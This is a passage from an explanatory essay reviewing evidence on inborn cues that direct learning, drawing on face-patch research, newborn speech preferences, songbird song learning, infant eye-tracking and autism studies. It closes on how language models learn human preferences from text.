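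The experiment therefore shows that the colliculus influences how a working face patch processes a picture, even when the eyes have no need to move, but it doesn't show that the influence is specific to faces. The colliculus helps direct attention, and an animal that attends less to part of its view may process everything there less sharply. According to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, face-patch cells first respond to any object and then quickly switch to faces alone. Losing input from the colliculus might weaken the first stage, slow the switch, or both.

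The adult colliculus also does not seem to be an independent source of information. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) silenced the relay to the visual cortex. The colliculus stopped responding, even to moving, flickering and looming patterns chosen to suit its direct input from the retina. So the information that the face patch receives through the colliculus may come from an earlier part of the cortex.

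The face patch in the silencing experiment had also formed long before the experiment began, so the results don't show whether the signal that sharpens the patch's response also helped to create it. To find out, researchers would have to silence the colliculus in newborn monkeys for weeks while ensuring that they saw faces as often and as directly as other monkeys did. If their face patches developed normally, the colliculus would matter mainly because it turns the eyes. If the patches stayed weak, the colliculus probably also sends a signal that helps the cortex learn.

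## Do speech and birdsong depend on built-in cues?

A newborn has never seen a face, but she has probably been hearing her mother's voice for about three months, so an inborn interest in speech is even harder to demonstrate than an inborn interest in faces. Young songbirds also have to learn their own species' sounds, and experimenters can control almost everything a hand-reared bird hears. They can even take the sound that seems to mark a song as worth learning and add it to another species' song.

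### What newborns will suck to hear

Psychologists test which sounds a newborn prefers by giving her a pacifier that measures how often and how hard she sucks. A hard suck turns on a sound, which is speech in some periods and something else in others. If she sucks more for the speech, they say she prefers it. *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen* describes an experiment in which babies sucked more when their sucking controlled the sounds, so they seem to be trying to hear something. But babies also suck hard when they are excited. Athena Vouloumanos, who ran several of the main experiments, told Science Update that extra sucking could mean that a baby prefers speech or that speech arouses her more.

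In *Listening to language at birth* (2007), Vouloumanos and Werker compared spoken nonsense words with computer-made tones. The tones followed the pitch and main frequencies of the speech, so they had its melody but did not sound like a voice. According to a McGill University announcement, *When do babies develop a love of speech?* (2006), 20 newborns sucked about 15 percent more for the speech. During the session, their sucking increased for the words and decreased for the tones. Vouloumanos concluded that at least part of the preference does not depend on experience.

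The experiment can't establish this, because the words differed from the tones in several ways, any of which could explain the preference. A voice is a natural sound, it comes from a vocal tract, and babies have heard voices before.

Vouloumanos and colleagues (2010) removed the first two differences by replacing the tones with the calls of rhesus monkeys. Thirty newborns showed no preference between the calls and speech. In Live Science's *Monkey's Voice Good as Human's for Newborn Babies*, Vouloumanos recalls testing more babies, aged 10 to 96 hours, because she couldn't believe the result. The newborns preferred both speech and monkey calls to synthetic sounds, and the two preferences were about equally strong. Three-month-olds did prefer speech to monkey calls. In another experiment, three-month-olds also preferred foreign-language speech to coughs and other human noises.

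One explanation is that babies are born with a detector for primate voices in general, and that experience narrows their preference to speech. Such a detector would be crude, but it would rarely mislead a baby, because the only primates most babies hear are people.

### Speech or any voice?

The evidence for a contrast between newborns and three-month-olds is weaker than it looks, because two small groups may not differ reliably even if only one shows a preference. Issard, Tsuji and Cristia, in *Infants' preference for speech is stable*, therefore combined 38 experiments on 791 infants up to a year old. They excluded infants at risk of developmental disorders, some of whom may attend less to speech. On average, the infants showed a moderate preference for speech over other sounds.

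The researchers then tested three possible reasons for the preference. If babies prefer speech because it is vocal, the preference should be weaker when the alternative is another vocal sound, such as an animal call. If they prefer it because it is natural, the preference should be weaker when the alternative is another natural sound, such as wind or a heartbeat. If they prefer it because it is familiar, the preference should be stronger for their native language and grow with age. None of these factors, including age, made a reliable difference. Issard and colleagues concluded that babies seem to prefer speech itself, from birth onward.

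The average preference is fairly secure. The pattern of results suggested that some studies with weak or negative findings had gone unpublished, but a preference remained after the researchers corrected for this. The conclusion about newborns is less secure, because every newborn in the collection had heard speech in their native language, and nobody had tested newborns with coughs or with any animal call except a monkey's. The experiments were also small, so a real difference between ages or sounds could easily have gone undetected.

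In the researchers' own graphs, newborns' preference for speech was, if anything, larger when the other sound was not vocal. That difference was not statistically reliable, but it is what we would expect if newborns liked voices in general. The experiment with monkey calls is still the most direct evidence on whether newborns prefer speech to other primate voices.

*The specificity of the neural response to speech at birth* (May, Gervain and colleagues, 2018) compared newborns' brain responses to English, which they had heard in the womb, with their responses to Spanish and to Silbo Gomero, a whistled language from the Canary Islands. Areas toward the front of the temporal lobe responded to both spoken languages but not to the whistling. A detector for speech would explain this, but so would a detector for voices, because a whistle lacks the rich harmonics of a voice.

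Comparing speech with other voices would be more informative. Cristia, Minagawa and Dupoux (2014), in *Responses to Vocalizations and Auditory Controls in the Human Newborn Brain*, played 40 newborns French and Arabic speech, human emotional sounds, macaque calls, and scrambled sounds without the resonances of a voice. Using fNIRS, they detected responses to sound at three places on the left side of the head, but none of these responses was reliably stronger for one kind of sound than for another. However, many of the babies were asleep, and the signal was weaker than in a similar study of four-month-olds, so the study may have missed distinctions that the newborn brain makes.

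Dolan (2026), in *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech, study finds*, reports that researchers found a stronger response in newborns' brains to infants' cries than to spoken sentences. The researchers suggest that the brain may favour sounds that a baby can make herself. This is some evidence against the idea that speech has the highest priority at birth, though a strong response to a cry might reflect alarm and have little to do with learning.

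The brain favours speech more clearly a few weeks later. In *Neural specialization for speech in the first months of life*, Shultz and colleagues scanned infants between one and four months old while they heard speech, other human sounds, monkey calls and footsteps. Parts of the left temporal and frontal cortex responded to all of these, but generally most to speech. Over those months, the left temporal cortex came to respond less to the other sounds, which may be part of how the cortex specialises in speech.

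### Learning before birth

Sound reaches a fetus much more readily than light does. Bone and fluid muffle the higher frequencies of her mother's voice, but she can hear well enough to process it by about three months before birth. DeCasper and Fifer found that newborns changed how they sucked to hear their own mother reading a nursery rhyme. The babies had spent no more than 12 hours with their mothers since birth, so they had probably learned the voice in the womb.

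Fetuses may also learn something about the sounds of a particular language. Bower's *Language learning may begin before birth* describes an experiment in which babies 7 to 75 hours old heard vowels when they sucked. They treated variants of a vowel from their own language as similar but reacted differently to foreign vowels.

A baby who can learn this much before birth could also learn to like speech. Such learning might also explain a liking for monkey calls, even though hardly any fetus has heard them. Polver, Miller-Viacava and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developmental origins of natural sound perception* that monkey calls resemble speech in their harmonics and in how slowly their loudness changes. A fetus who learned to like these features in her mother's voice might like them in a monkey's voice too.

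Newborns may also have a broader preference for natural sounds. Polver and colleagues describe evidence that they prefer natural-sounding water to an artificial version in which the length of each tiny burst of sound depends differently on its pitch. This could mean that evolution has tuned human hearing to the statistics of natural sounds. But a fetus hears watery sounds as well as voices, so this preference might also come from experience.

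Experimenters can't stop a human fetus from hearing voices the way they can stop a chick from seeing faces. Newborns whose mothers are deaf and seldom speak might provide a partial test, though they would still have heard other people in the womb. The evidence so far fits an inborn preference for voices, one learned in the womb, or a mix of both.

### Lemur calls and dinosaurs

Babies prefer to listen to voices, and other experiments test whether a voice also changes what they learn. A baby sees eight pictures of one kind of animal, such as dinosaurs, for 20 seconds each, and hears a sound as each picture appears. She then sees two new pictures side by side in silence, perhaps another dinosaur and a fish. She should look longer at one of them if she has noticed what the dinosaurs have in common, and about equally at both if she hasn't.

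Three- and four-month-olds can form a category from pictures if they hear speech with them, but not if they hear simple tones or speech played backwards. Ferry, Hespos and Waxman (2013), in *Nonhuman primate vocalizations support categorization in very young human infants*, found that lemur calls helped them as much as speech did, although few of the babies had probably heard a lemur before. By six months, speech still helped but lemur calls no longer did.

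Birdsong doesn't seem to help even the younger babies form categories. Woodruff Carr, Perszyk and Waxman (2021), in *Birdsong fails to support object categorization in human infants*, played zebra finch song to 23 three- and four-month-olds. In the test, the babies spent 49 percent of their looking time on the new kind of animal, very close to the 50 percent expected by chance. This average could hide two opposite preferences that cancel out, because younger babies who have formed the category tend to look longer at the familiar kind of animal, and older ones at the new kind. The researchers looked for a change with age and found none, which makes it more likely that the babies had failed to form the category.

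Six-month-olds might stop benefiting from lemur calls because they never hear any. In *Listening to the calls of the wild*, Perszyk and Waxman (2016) tested this by playing 14 seven-month-olds a Mozart piano concerto with two minutes of lemur calls scattered through it. Right afterwards, these babies formed the category while hearing lemur calls, and looked at the new kind of animal for 57 percent of the test. Another 14 babies, who heard backward speech both in the music and with the pictures, looked at it for 47 percent. A third group heard the lemur recording repeatedly at home for about six weeks, starting at four and a half months. At six months, lemur calls still helped them form the category, and they looked at the new kind of animal for 59 percent of the test.

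A little exposure made lemur calls useful again but did not do the same for backward speech. This suggests that babies start with some limits on which sounds can help them learn, and that experience then selects among those sounds. The groups were small, though, and by seven months the babies had heard a lot of speech. Lemur calls may have been easier to get used to because they sounded more like ordinary voices.

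These results go beyond a listening preference, because babies who heard speech learned more without looking longer. Woodruff Carr and colleagues found no reliable difference between how long babies looked at the dinosaurs with birdsong and with speech, and earlier experiments had found much the same for other sounds. If speech simply made the pictures more interesting, we would expect it to make babies look longer. Instead, it seems to change what they learn from each look.

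Second, the sounds babies prefer are not always the ones that help them learn. Three-month-olds already prefer speech to monkey calls, but lemur calls still help them form categories. In an experiment that Polver and colleagues describe, four-month-olds liked a starling's song as much as Mandarin speech, yet zebra finch song does not help babies of that age form categories. These comparisons are loose because the preference and learning experiments used different species. Still, they suggest that a sound can attract a baby without helping her learn. If so, a preference for a sound does not prove that it is a salience signal.

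Nobody knows what the helpful sounds have in common. It probably isn't average pitch, because the finch song was closer to speech in pitch than the lemur calls were. *Rhythm May Be Key to Linking Language and Cognition in Young Infants* uses machine learning to argue for rhythm. This fits the finding that German, which has a rhythm similar to English, helps babies who are learning English, whereas Cantonese does not. But the cue can't be sound alone, because Novack, Chan and Waxman (2022) report in *I See What You Are Saying* that American Sign Language also helps hearing babies form categories from the age of four months. Babies may detect rhythm by sight as well as by hearing, or they may respond to any sign that someone is addressing them, as Reynolds's account of language would predict.

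These experiments also don't establish that an innate detector helps babies learn speech. By three months, a baby has often heard people talk while they show her things, so she may have learned that speech is a reason to study what is in front of her. In the experiments, she learns a category of animal, such as dinosaurs. A sound that helps her do this would be useful when she starts to learn words, but the experiments don't show that it helps her cortex build a model of speech.

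### Recognising a song before learning it

Like a baby, a young songbird has to pick out the right sounds to learn from. It learns to sing by listening to adults of its own species, but it may hear several other species from the nest. If a built-in cue solves this problem, the bird should respond to its own species' song before it has learned any song.

Whaling and colleagues (1997) tested this in young white-crowned sparrows that had not yet learned to sing. The birds called more when they heard phrases from their own species' song than when they heard phrases from other species' songs, so they recognised something about their species' song before they could produce it.

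A bird might still have learned this preference from its father. To test this, Wheatcroft and Qvarnström had parents of two closely related European species, the pied flycatcher and the collared flycatcher, raise each other's young. The nestlings still responded more strongly to their own species' song. Some might have heard their own species singing nearby, but they had much more reason to learn the song of the adults that fed them.

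A bird could recognize its own species' song without that recognition affecting what it learns. A nestling might call when it hears the song because it usually means a parent is coming with food. To find out whether the cue guides learning, experimenters have to separate it from the song it normally accompanies.

### Moving the cue

The song of a white-crowned sparrow begins with a whistle. Young males normally don't learn the sounds of other species, even if they hear them often. In *A species-specific acoustic cue for selective song learning in the white-crowned sparrow*, Soha and Marler (2000) put the whistle in front of such sounds, and the young birds learned them.

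The whistle contained no information about the foreign phrases that followed it, so the birds had to learn those phrases from the recording. This fits the salience proposal, in which a built-in detector directs what a general learner models. The birds evidently could learn the foreign sounds all along but normally didn't, and a simple cue was enough to make them do so.

The whistle is still part of the sparrow's own song, however, so a young bird might have treated the recording as an odd version of that song and learned all of it. The brown-headed cowbird is a cleaner case because its cue is a separate call, made by a bird other than the singer. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests, so a young cowbird grows up without adults of its own kind. Yet a male later has to learn a cowbird song that attracts females, and a female has to learn to recognise suitable males.

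Adult female cowbirds make a chattering call all year, often in reply to a male's song they like. The call sounds much the same everywhere, and young cowbirds are attracted to it even if they have never heard an adult. In 2001, Hauber, Russo and Sherman proposed that it acts as a password, an unlearned cue that leads a young bird to learn whatever goes with it.

Louder, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *An Acoustic Password Enhances Auditory Learning in Juvenile Brood Parasitic Cowbirds*, tested the idea on seven males hand-raised away from adult birds. Starting at 70 to 80 days old, each male heard canary recordings for an hour a day over 30 days. A cowbird chatter call immediately followed each canary song for three of the males, and a mourning dove's coo followed it for the other four. The researchers used canary song because male cowbirds raised in isolation still sing something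 like normal cowbird song, which would have made learning from cowbird recordings hard to detect.

The researchers then recorded five bouts of singing from each male and compared them with the canary's song. The three males that had heard the chatter call sang more like the canary than the other four (p = 0.04), and their songs had a clearer, less noisy tone (p = 0.005). But none of the birds copied the canary well. Louder and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the limits of a cowbird's voice, the short training and the lack of a live tutor.

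The groups were very small, with three chatter males and four others. Seven birds can be divided into groups of these sizes in only 35 ways, so even if every chatter male had copied the canary better than every other male, chance alone would produce that result once in 35 experiments. The two groups actually overlapped somewhat. The experiment also had no group that heard the canary without another bird's call, so the chatter call may have helped the males learn, or the coo may have put the others off.

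A sparrow's whistle comes first and could alert a young bird to what follows, but the chatter call came after the canary song, too late to make the bird listen more closely to the song it had just heard. If the effect is real, perhaps the call strengthened the bird's fresh memory of the song or worked as a reward. Or perhaps the males learned over the month that canary song meant a chatter call was coming, and began to listen for it.

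### What the cowbirds' brains showed

Louder and colleagues also looked for signs of learning in the birds' brains. They played each male the canary song for half an hour, without the chatter call or the coo, then measured gene activity in the auditory forebrain, which helps songbirds remember songs. Of 12,045 genes, 32 differed in activity between the two groups, by a standard that allows roughly one false positive in ten. Genes involved in the growth of neurons and their connections tended to be more active in the males that had heard the chatter call.

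This fits the idea that the call makes the brain more ready to learn. But the researchers measured gene activity after a month of training, when the two groups already sang differently. The difference in gene activity might therefore have resulted from the males' learning rather than caused it.

The chatter call might have made the males livelier or more attentive in general, without marking any particular song. A second experiment tested this possibility with eight young females. Each female heard two canary songs every day for two weeks, one followed by a chatter call and the other by a coo. If the call only made her more alert in general, she should have learned both songs about equally well.

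Female cowbirds don't sing, and these were too young for the usual tests of which songs they like. Louder and colleagues therefore played each female one of her two songs alone and measured the activity of six genes. In zebra finches, these genes respond less to familiar songs. All six were less active when the females heard the song that had been paired with the chatter call, and four of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers did not correct for testing six genes, but those four differences remain significant after a simple correction.

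The females' results are better evidence than the males' that the call marks a particular song, because every female had heard both pairings. But those results depend on a sign of familiarity that other researchers identified in a different species. They don't show that a female cowbird would recognise the song months later, or prefer a male that sang it.

### From birds to babies

The bird experiments test a learning cue more directly than the newborn experiments do. When a newborn sucks to hear speech, speech is both the possible cue and the thing she has to learn, so nobody can remove the cue and leave the rest of the speech unchanged. Soha and Marler could remove the whistle without changing the rest of the song, and Louder and colleagues could do the same with the chatter call. They could also control how much of each song the birds heard and measure how well they learned it.

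The experiments with dinosaur pictures come closer, because the researchers changed the sound and kept the pictures the same. But the babies had heard voices for months, whereas the cowbirds had never heard an adult cowbird. The babies also learned about the pictures rather than about a sound their species makes.

Woodruff Carr and colleagues note that songbirds and humans both learn to produce complex sounds from others of their kind, during a sensitive period early in life, and that some of the same genes are involved. Because of these similarities, the bird experiments make it more plausible that evolution could give a human baby a simple cue for what to learn.

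However, babies may need a password much less than cowbirds do. A cowbird that copied the birds that raised it would learn the wrong song, so natural selection would have strongly favored a password. A baby who learned whatever sounds the people around her made most often would learn speech anyway. A cue might still keep her from spending too much effort on the sounds of doors and dogs, but it could probably be vaguer than a cowbird's. A preference for voices in general might be enough.

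Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language, so a detector for speech sounds can't be essential for learning language. If humans do have a built-in cue, it may be a rhythm that hands can produce as well as voices, or a sign that someone is trying to communicate. Or there may be several cues, any one of which is enough.

Nobody has yet found a small feature of speech that makes a baby learn whatever comes with it, as the whistle does for sparrows. Researchers could look for one by adding a likely cue, such as the rhythm of speech, to sounds that no voice could make and testing whether babies learn patterns in those sounds more easily. The melody of speech seems less promising on its own, because the tones in Vouloumanos and Werker's experiment had it and newborns sucked less and less to hear them.

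## How reliably do these signals work in people and animals?

Nearly every child learns a language, in crowded homes and quiet ones, and even in communities where adults seldom talk directly to babies. In the discussion of his 2020 post, Byrnes treated this as a sign that salience signals can be dependable. If a lower brain region does flag speech for the cortex, as he believes, it works in almost every child.

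Nearly all babies learn language, but they could do so even if the inborn signal often failed. Suppose any one of three things would be enough to draw a baby's attention to speech: an inborn detector, caregivers who keep talking to her, or lips that move in time with the sounds. If each failed for one baby in ten, independently of the others, all three would fail for only one baby in a thousand. So the near-universal success of language learning is weak evidence that the detector works well, or that it exists.

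As one of Byrnes's critics argued, exposure to speech alone might be enough. Caregivers also direct some of a baby's attention. They bring their faces close, wait until the baby is looking, and repeat themselves. Upbringing may also affect how much babies look at faces. *Cross‐Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Development of Infants' Positive Reactivity* (2025) reports that Kichwa infants, from an Indigenous people of the Andes, looked at an experimenter's face more than infants from Münster, Germany, did. However, the researchers followed only 38 babies and found no difference when they considered four and a half months alone.

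### Deaf and blind children

Deaf children of signing parents learn to sign at about the age when hearing children learn to speak. But most deaf children have hearing parents, and some of them grow up with very little language they can perceive. These children usually have attentive caregivers, and their brains presumably respond to faces and movement like anyone else's. They often invent gestures that have some of the structure of a language but fall well short of a full one, and starting sign language late can cause lasting difficulties. When new schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together from the late 1970s, the children created a new sign language. So children bring much to language learning, but inborn signals can't make up for a lack of people to share a language with.

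The development of children blind from birth helps show how much a face detector matters, because they never see a face. They still come to know people by voice and touch, and to understand what others want and believe. As adults, they think about other people's beliefs using much the same brain regions as sighted people. But many reach some milestones later than sighted children, such as realising that someone else can hold a false belief. Doctors also diagnose autism more often in blind children, though some of the usual signs, such as a lack of eye contact, are weak evidence of autism in a child who can't see.

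A visual signal therefore isn't necessary for social understanding. Losing it may delay that understanding, but blind children also miss everything else that sight provides, including gestures, expressions and where people are looking, so the delay can't be attributed to the detector alone.

### What twins reveal

Babies with normal sight also differ in how much they look at people, and twin studies can estimate how far genes explain the differences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Constantino, Kennon-McGill and colleagues (2017), in *Infant viewing of social scenes is under genetic control*, showed videos of caregivers and children to 41 pairs of identical twins and 42 pairs of fraternal twins, who were about 21 months old on average. The correlation in time spent looking at eyes was 0.91 between identical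 twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. Fifteen months later, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.25 among the twins who returned.

Identical twins also resembled each other when they had watched different videos. Constantino and colleagues infer that the genes probably affect how actively toddlers seek social information, rather than how they respond to particular features. But a detector for eyes would respond to the eyes in any video, so two children with equally strong detectors would resemble each other even if they watched different videos.

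Neither result shows that looking at eyes is inborn. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a group that is associated with genetic differences. Having two legs is clearly inborn, yet its heritability is close to zero, because most people who lack a leg lost it through injury or illness. If every baby had an equally good face detector, the detector's heritability would be zero too.

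In *Infants' looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation* (2023), Portugal, Viktorsson and colleagues came closer to testing the detector by showing 536 five-month-old twins a face among four other things, such as a car and a phone. The babies looked at the face first in 30 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent expected by chance, and spent 44 percent of their looking time on it. Heritability was only 0.19 for the first look, which many researchers attribute to brain regions below the cortex, and 0.46 for total looking time.

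The researchers suggest that first looks vary little genetically because turning toward faces matters so much for survival. Another possible explanation is that the test could hardly distinguish babies with strong detectors from babies with weak ones. Each baby saw only about six displays, and if every baby had exactly the same 30 percent chance of looking at the face first, luck alone would spread their scores about as widely as in the study.

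It did show that faces attract babies' attention only modestly on any one occasion. A salience signal doesn't have to direct every glance, since a small bias adds up over thousands of them. Differences between babies in the strength of this bias may not matter much either. Babies who looked longer at the faces understood slightly more words at 14 months, but looking time explained less than 2 percent of the differences in vocabulary and was not reliably linked to the words they said at 24 months. We would expect roughly this result if extra attention affects how soon a child learns something more than whether she learns it.

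There may not be a single social signal to measure. Viktorsson and Astor (2026), in *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures*, tested 50 ten-month-olds on how much they preferred faces to objects, how much they preferred eyes to mouths, and how often they followed someone's gaze. None of the three measures reliably predicted another. A study of this size would often miss a correlation below about 0.4, so the measures may be weakly related, but they don't seem to measure the same thing.

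### Eye-looking in autistic infants

Autistic people often look at faces and eyes less than other people do, which led some researchers to suspect that an inborn social signal is weak or missing from birth. Jones and Klin tested this in *Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants* (2013). They recruited 59 babies with an autistic sibling and 51 with no autistic relatives. They recorded where the babies looked while watching scenes of caregivers, and repeated this at ten ages from 2 to 24 months. The main analysis compared 11 boys later diagnosed with autism with 25 boys who developed typically.

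At two months, the autistic boys and the typical boys looked at eyes about equally. Over the next four months, the share of time the typical boys spent looking at eyes rose by 3.6 percentage points a month, while the autistic boys' share fell by 4.8. By age two, the autistic boys looked at eyes about half as much as the typical boys and at objects about twice as much. Jones and Klin had expected the groups to differ from the start, and they said their results contradicted this.

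The timing fits the idea of two systems. The autistic boys may have had a normal early signal and then diverged as the cortex took over and their own learning began to guide their eyes. But nobody tested these boys as newborns. *Face processing in animal models* (Sgadò, Pross and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which newborns with a raised likelihood of autism responded less to face-like patterns. Those studies don't settle the matter, because most such babies turn out not to be autistic. Of the 59 siblings that Jones and Klin followed, 12 received a diagnosis.

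Later findings are less clear. Neuroscience News' *Born to Connect* describes a Yale study in which babies who had stronger connections in a brain network for perceiving people soon after birth looked more at faces at four months. The correlation was 0.46 in 37 babies, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.7. If the link is real, it suggests that the cortex helps to direct social attention very early. *Sit and face the world* (2025) lists studies of babies with an autistic sibling that variously found less looking at faces, more looking, or a difference only when the face was speaking. When researchers tracked babies' eyes during live interaction, those later diagnosed with autism differed very little from the rest in how much they looked toward faces.

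Autistic infants seem, on average, to look at social things less than non-autistic infants do. *Eye-Tracking as a Screening Tool in the Early Diagnosis of Autism* (2025) pooled nine studies and found a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. The groups overlap a good deal, though. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of autistic infants look at social things more than the average non-autistic infant does.

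### Looking away and losing interest

The social motivation theory explains the difference by proposing that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life, so they attend to people less, get less practice and develop social skills differently. Unruh and Mosconi (2026) review the brain-scan evidence in *Reward processing differences in autism* and call it largely inconsistent. In one analysis that pooled many studies, autistic people showed less activity than others in some reward regions while they waited for a social reward, but more activity in several regions, including parts of the reward system, while they looked at the reward. A general lack of interest in people would not predict the second result.

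Many autistic people also say that the theory is wrong about them. *The Joy and the Pain of Being Alone* (2026) describes first-person accounts of a strong wish for friendship, sometimes based more on shared interests than on conversation. In *Camouflaging Autism in Pursuit of Friendship and Intimate Relationships*, Ridgway, Cooke and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight interview-based and similar studies of camouflaging, in which autistic people work to hide their differences. They found that it was a main strategy for making friends, and few people would put so much effort into getting something they didn't want. These studies show that autistic people can want friends very much, but not how common that wish is, because people who care less about company are probably less likely to camouflage.

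Someone may look away from a face because it is overwhelming. *Sensory-based visual attention in autism* (2026) suggests that many autistic people find social scenes unpredictable or overstimulating and turn to steadier things. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* describes a study of toddlers who went on to receive an autism diagnosis, in which a more predictable interaction led them to look more at faces. Byrnes similarly guesses that some autistic people react so strongly to eye contact and voices that they learn to avoid them. If so, a salience signal that is too strong could produce the same averted gaze as one that is too weak.

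Paying more attention to something also doesn't always mean knowing more about it. *Sensory–movement underpinnings of lifelong neurodivergence* (2025) cites work in which infants who looked more at eyes later had more trouble recognising faces. Perhaps they kept looking because they found faces hard to learn. Whatever the reason, the time someone spends looking at a face is a poor measure of what they know about the person and an even worse measure of how much they care about them.

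### Weakening the signal in chicks

Researchers can't experimentally weaken a human baby's social signals, but they have done something similar in chicks. They used valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that raises the likelihood of autism in children exposed to it in the womb. In the studies that Sgadò and colleagues review, chicks exposed to the drug before hatching are less inclined to approach a stuffed hen and respond less to lifelike movement and face-like patterns. Young monkeys exposed to the drug show something similar. In one study, macaques attended more to non-social pictures than their unexposed siblings did, and in another, marmosets spent less time looking at other marmosets.

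Matsushima, Izumi and Vallortigara (2024), in *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder*, argue that autism can arise in a similar way, when weaker early preferences disrupt later social learning. The chick experiments show that a change before hatching can weaken several social preferences at once. They give less support to the claim that weakened preferences then disrupt learning, because valproic acid alters the activity of many genes and may affect learning, movement or alertness as well as any detector. Researchers would need to show that treated chicks learn less about a hen because they approach her less, and that they catch up if someone keeps her in front of them. The boys who looked at eyes normally at two months also don't fit a simple version of this account.

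### Could a weak speech detector delay language?

Byrnes has conjectured that some children are slow to learn language because their inborn speech detector is less active than usual. His example was a child who, when busy playing, rarely turned toward someone who spoke to him, much as an adult might ignore birdsong. If speech seldom catches a child's attention, the child will get less practice at it.

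This is only a conjecture, and the clinical evidence partly fits it. About 7 percent of children have developmental language disorder, formerly called specific language impairment. Clinicians diagnose it when hearing loss, autism or another known condition doesn't account for a child's difficulty with language. The disorder runs in families, and affected children tend to do worse on tests of attention. But they often do worse on visual tests too, which a weak speech detector wouldn't explain. They also have particular trouble with verb endings and with repeating nonsense words, even when they are listening. Many still have difficulties as adults, long after they have heard enough speech to make up for a slow start.

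The conjecture may fit late talkers better, since many of them catch up by the time they start school. But the cause could run the other way, because a child who finds speech hard to follow may learn to ignore it. To find out which comes first, researchers could measure how strongly newborns prefer speech and follow them for several years. If Byrnes is right, the babies with the weakest preference should more often talk late, including those who can distinguish speech sounds well.

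### Signals that fire at the wrong thing

A strong signal can also lead an animal to the wrong target. Chicks readily imprint on coloured boxes, cylinders and balls. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019) describes how chicks that first lived with a green ball came to prefer it, then switched to a blue ball after living with that for a long time. In later experiments, chicks returned to their first preference after a few days alone, so an early mistake can persist even after the chick has learned to prefer something else.

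When a chick imprints on the wrong object, the fault lies mostly with the learning system, which will attach the chick to almost anything conspicuous if no hen is present. The chick's inborn preference for hen-like things can also mislead it. Chicks that have never seen another animal will approach a stuffed polecat, though a live one would eat them, and they like dots that move like a walking cat as much as dots that move like a walking hen. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* suggests that such a broad preference can still be useful if it operates mainly when a chick is alone and mildly stressed, in a place with more hens than predators.

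People see faces in electrical sockets and the fronts of cars, and monkeys look at such objects in much the same way. A baby who makes this mistake loses a few seconds at most, but a chick that imprints on a box will follow it. How accurate a detector needs to be therefore depends on what it triggers.

Some artificial objects attract animals more than the real thing does. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In the mid-twentieth century, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The chick's detector only had to distinguish a bill from the other things in a nest. No nest contained anything redder, thinner or more sharply striped than a bill, so there was no selection pressure for an upper limit on the response.

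### When the surroundings change

How often a crude detector is right depends on what is around it as well as on how it works. Suppose it fires at a fraction h of its proper targets and a fraction f of everything else, and that targets make up a fraction t of what the animal meets. When it fires, the chance that it has found a target is

ht / (ht + f(1 − t))

If a detector fires at 90 percent of parents and 5 percent of other things, and parents make up a fifth of what a young animal meets, 82 percent of its firings are at parents. If parents make up only a hundredth, that falls to 15 percent. The detector also becomes less reliable if new things appear that fit the cue. If parents still make up a fifth of what the animal meets, but the detector now fires at half of everything else, only 31 percent of its firings are at parents.

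A crude cue can be enough when, in an animal's usual surroundings, it nearly always comes from the right target. Three dark blobs near a newborn, for example, have nearly always belonged to someone looking after her. When people separate the cue from its target, the detector still responds to the cue, and the animal responds to the wrong thing. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which is the sea on a dark beach but may be a hotel on a built-up one. Males of an Australian jewel beetle try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like a female but much larger. Engineers face the same problem when something fools a detector in an artificial system.

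The surroundings can also lack the target, as they did for the monkeys raised by masked staff. A human baby has some protection against both problems. Her caregivers seek her out, they talk to her and touch her while she sees their faces, and within months she knows them well enough not to need the blobs. A turtle that crawls toward a hotel has no one to turn it around and may die before it can learn from the mistake.

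## Do AI systems model human preferences without such a signal?

A language model needs no detector to direct it toward people, because people wrote most of what it learns from. A program that learns by reward in a game or a warehouse, however, may learn about people only where they affect its score. Developers now combine the two methods, training a system on text and then reinforcing behaviour that scores well, but the results of the combination are easier to predict after looking at each method separately.

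### Text as a filter

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. That text already reflects what people care about, because writers leave out nearly everything that interests no one. For example, people mention clouds when they hope for rain, but nobody records the outline of every cloud. This selection does for a language model roughly what orienting does for a baby, so the model is unlikely to get stuck studying clouds the way Byrnes's curious machine did.

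Training a model to predict text also rewards it for inferring what people want. Suppose a story says that Maria has inherited some money and announces that she will finally buy a drum kit. Her neighbour works nights and sleeps during the day. The next sentence begins "When he hears the news, he is". A model that represents only how people usually react to a friend's good news might favour "pleased" and give "worried" a probability of 1 in 100. A model that represents the neighbour's wish to sleep might give "worried" a probability of 1 in 2. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the next word, so if that word is "worried", the loss would fall from 4.6 to 0.7.

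A model could get part of this gain without learning anything about what people want, because "drum kit" and "neighbour" often come before complaints. But this association fails if the neighbour is deaf or plays the bass. In a large and varied collection of text, modelling what people want should work in more cases than relying on word associations. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that social reasoning might emerge from this kind of training alone, though it also tries training models directly to predict what a person will say next.

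### Predicting choices in experiments

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) adapted Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, to predict human choices. The model was trained further on 160 psychology experiments written out in words, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. This training counted only errors in predicting those choices, and it adjusted only numbers added to the model, which were 0.15 percent as many as the original ones.

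The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back. It gave the choices these people made an average probability (a geometric mean) of 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama before the extra training. Specialised models that psychologists developed for particular kinds of experiment managed about 57 percent where they were available, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. It also beat them on a game in which the researchers had replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Llama, with no special training on psychology experiments, did about as well on average as the specialised models.

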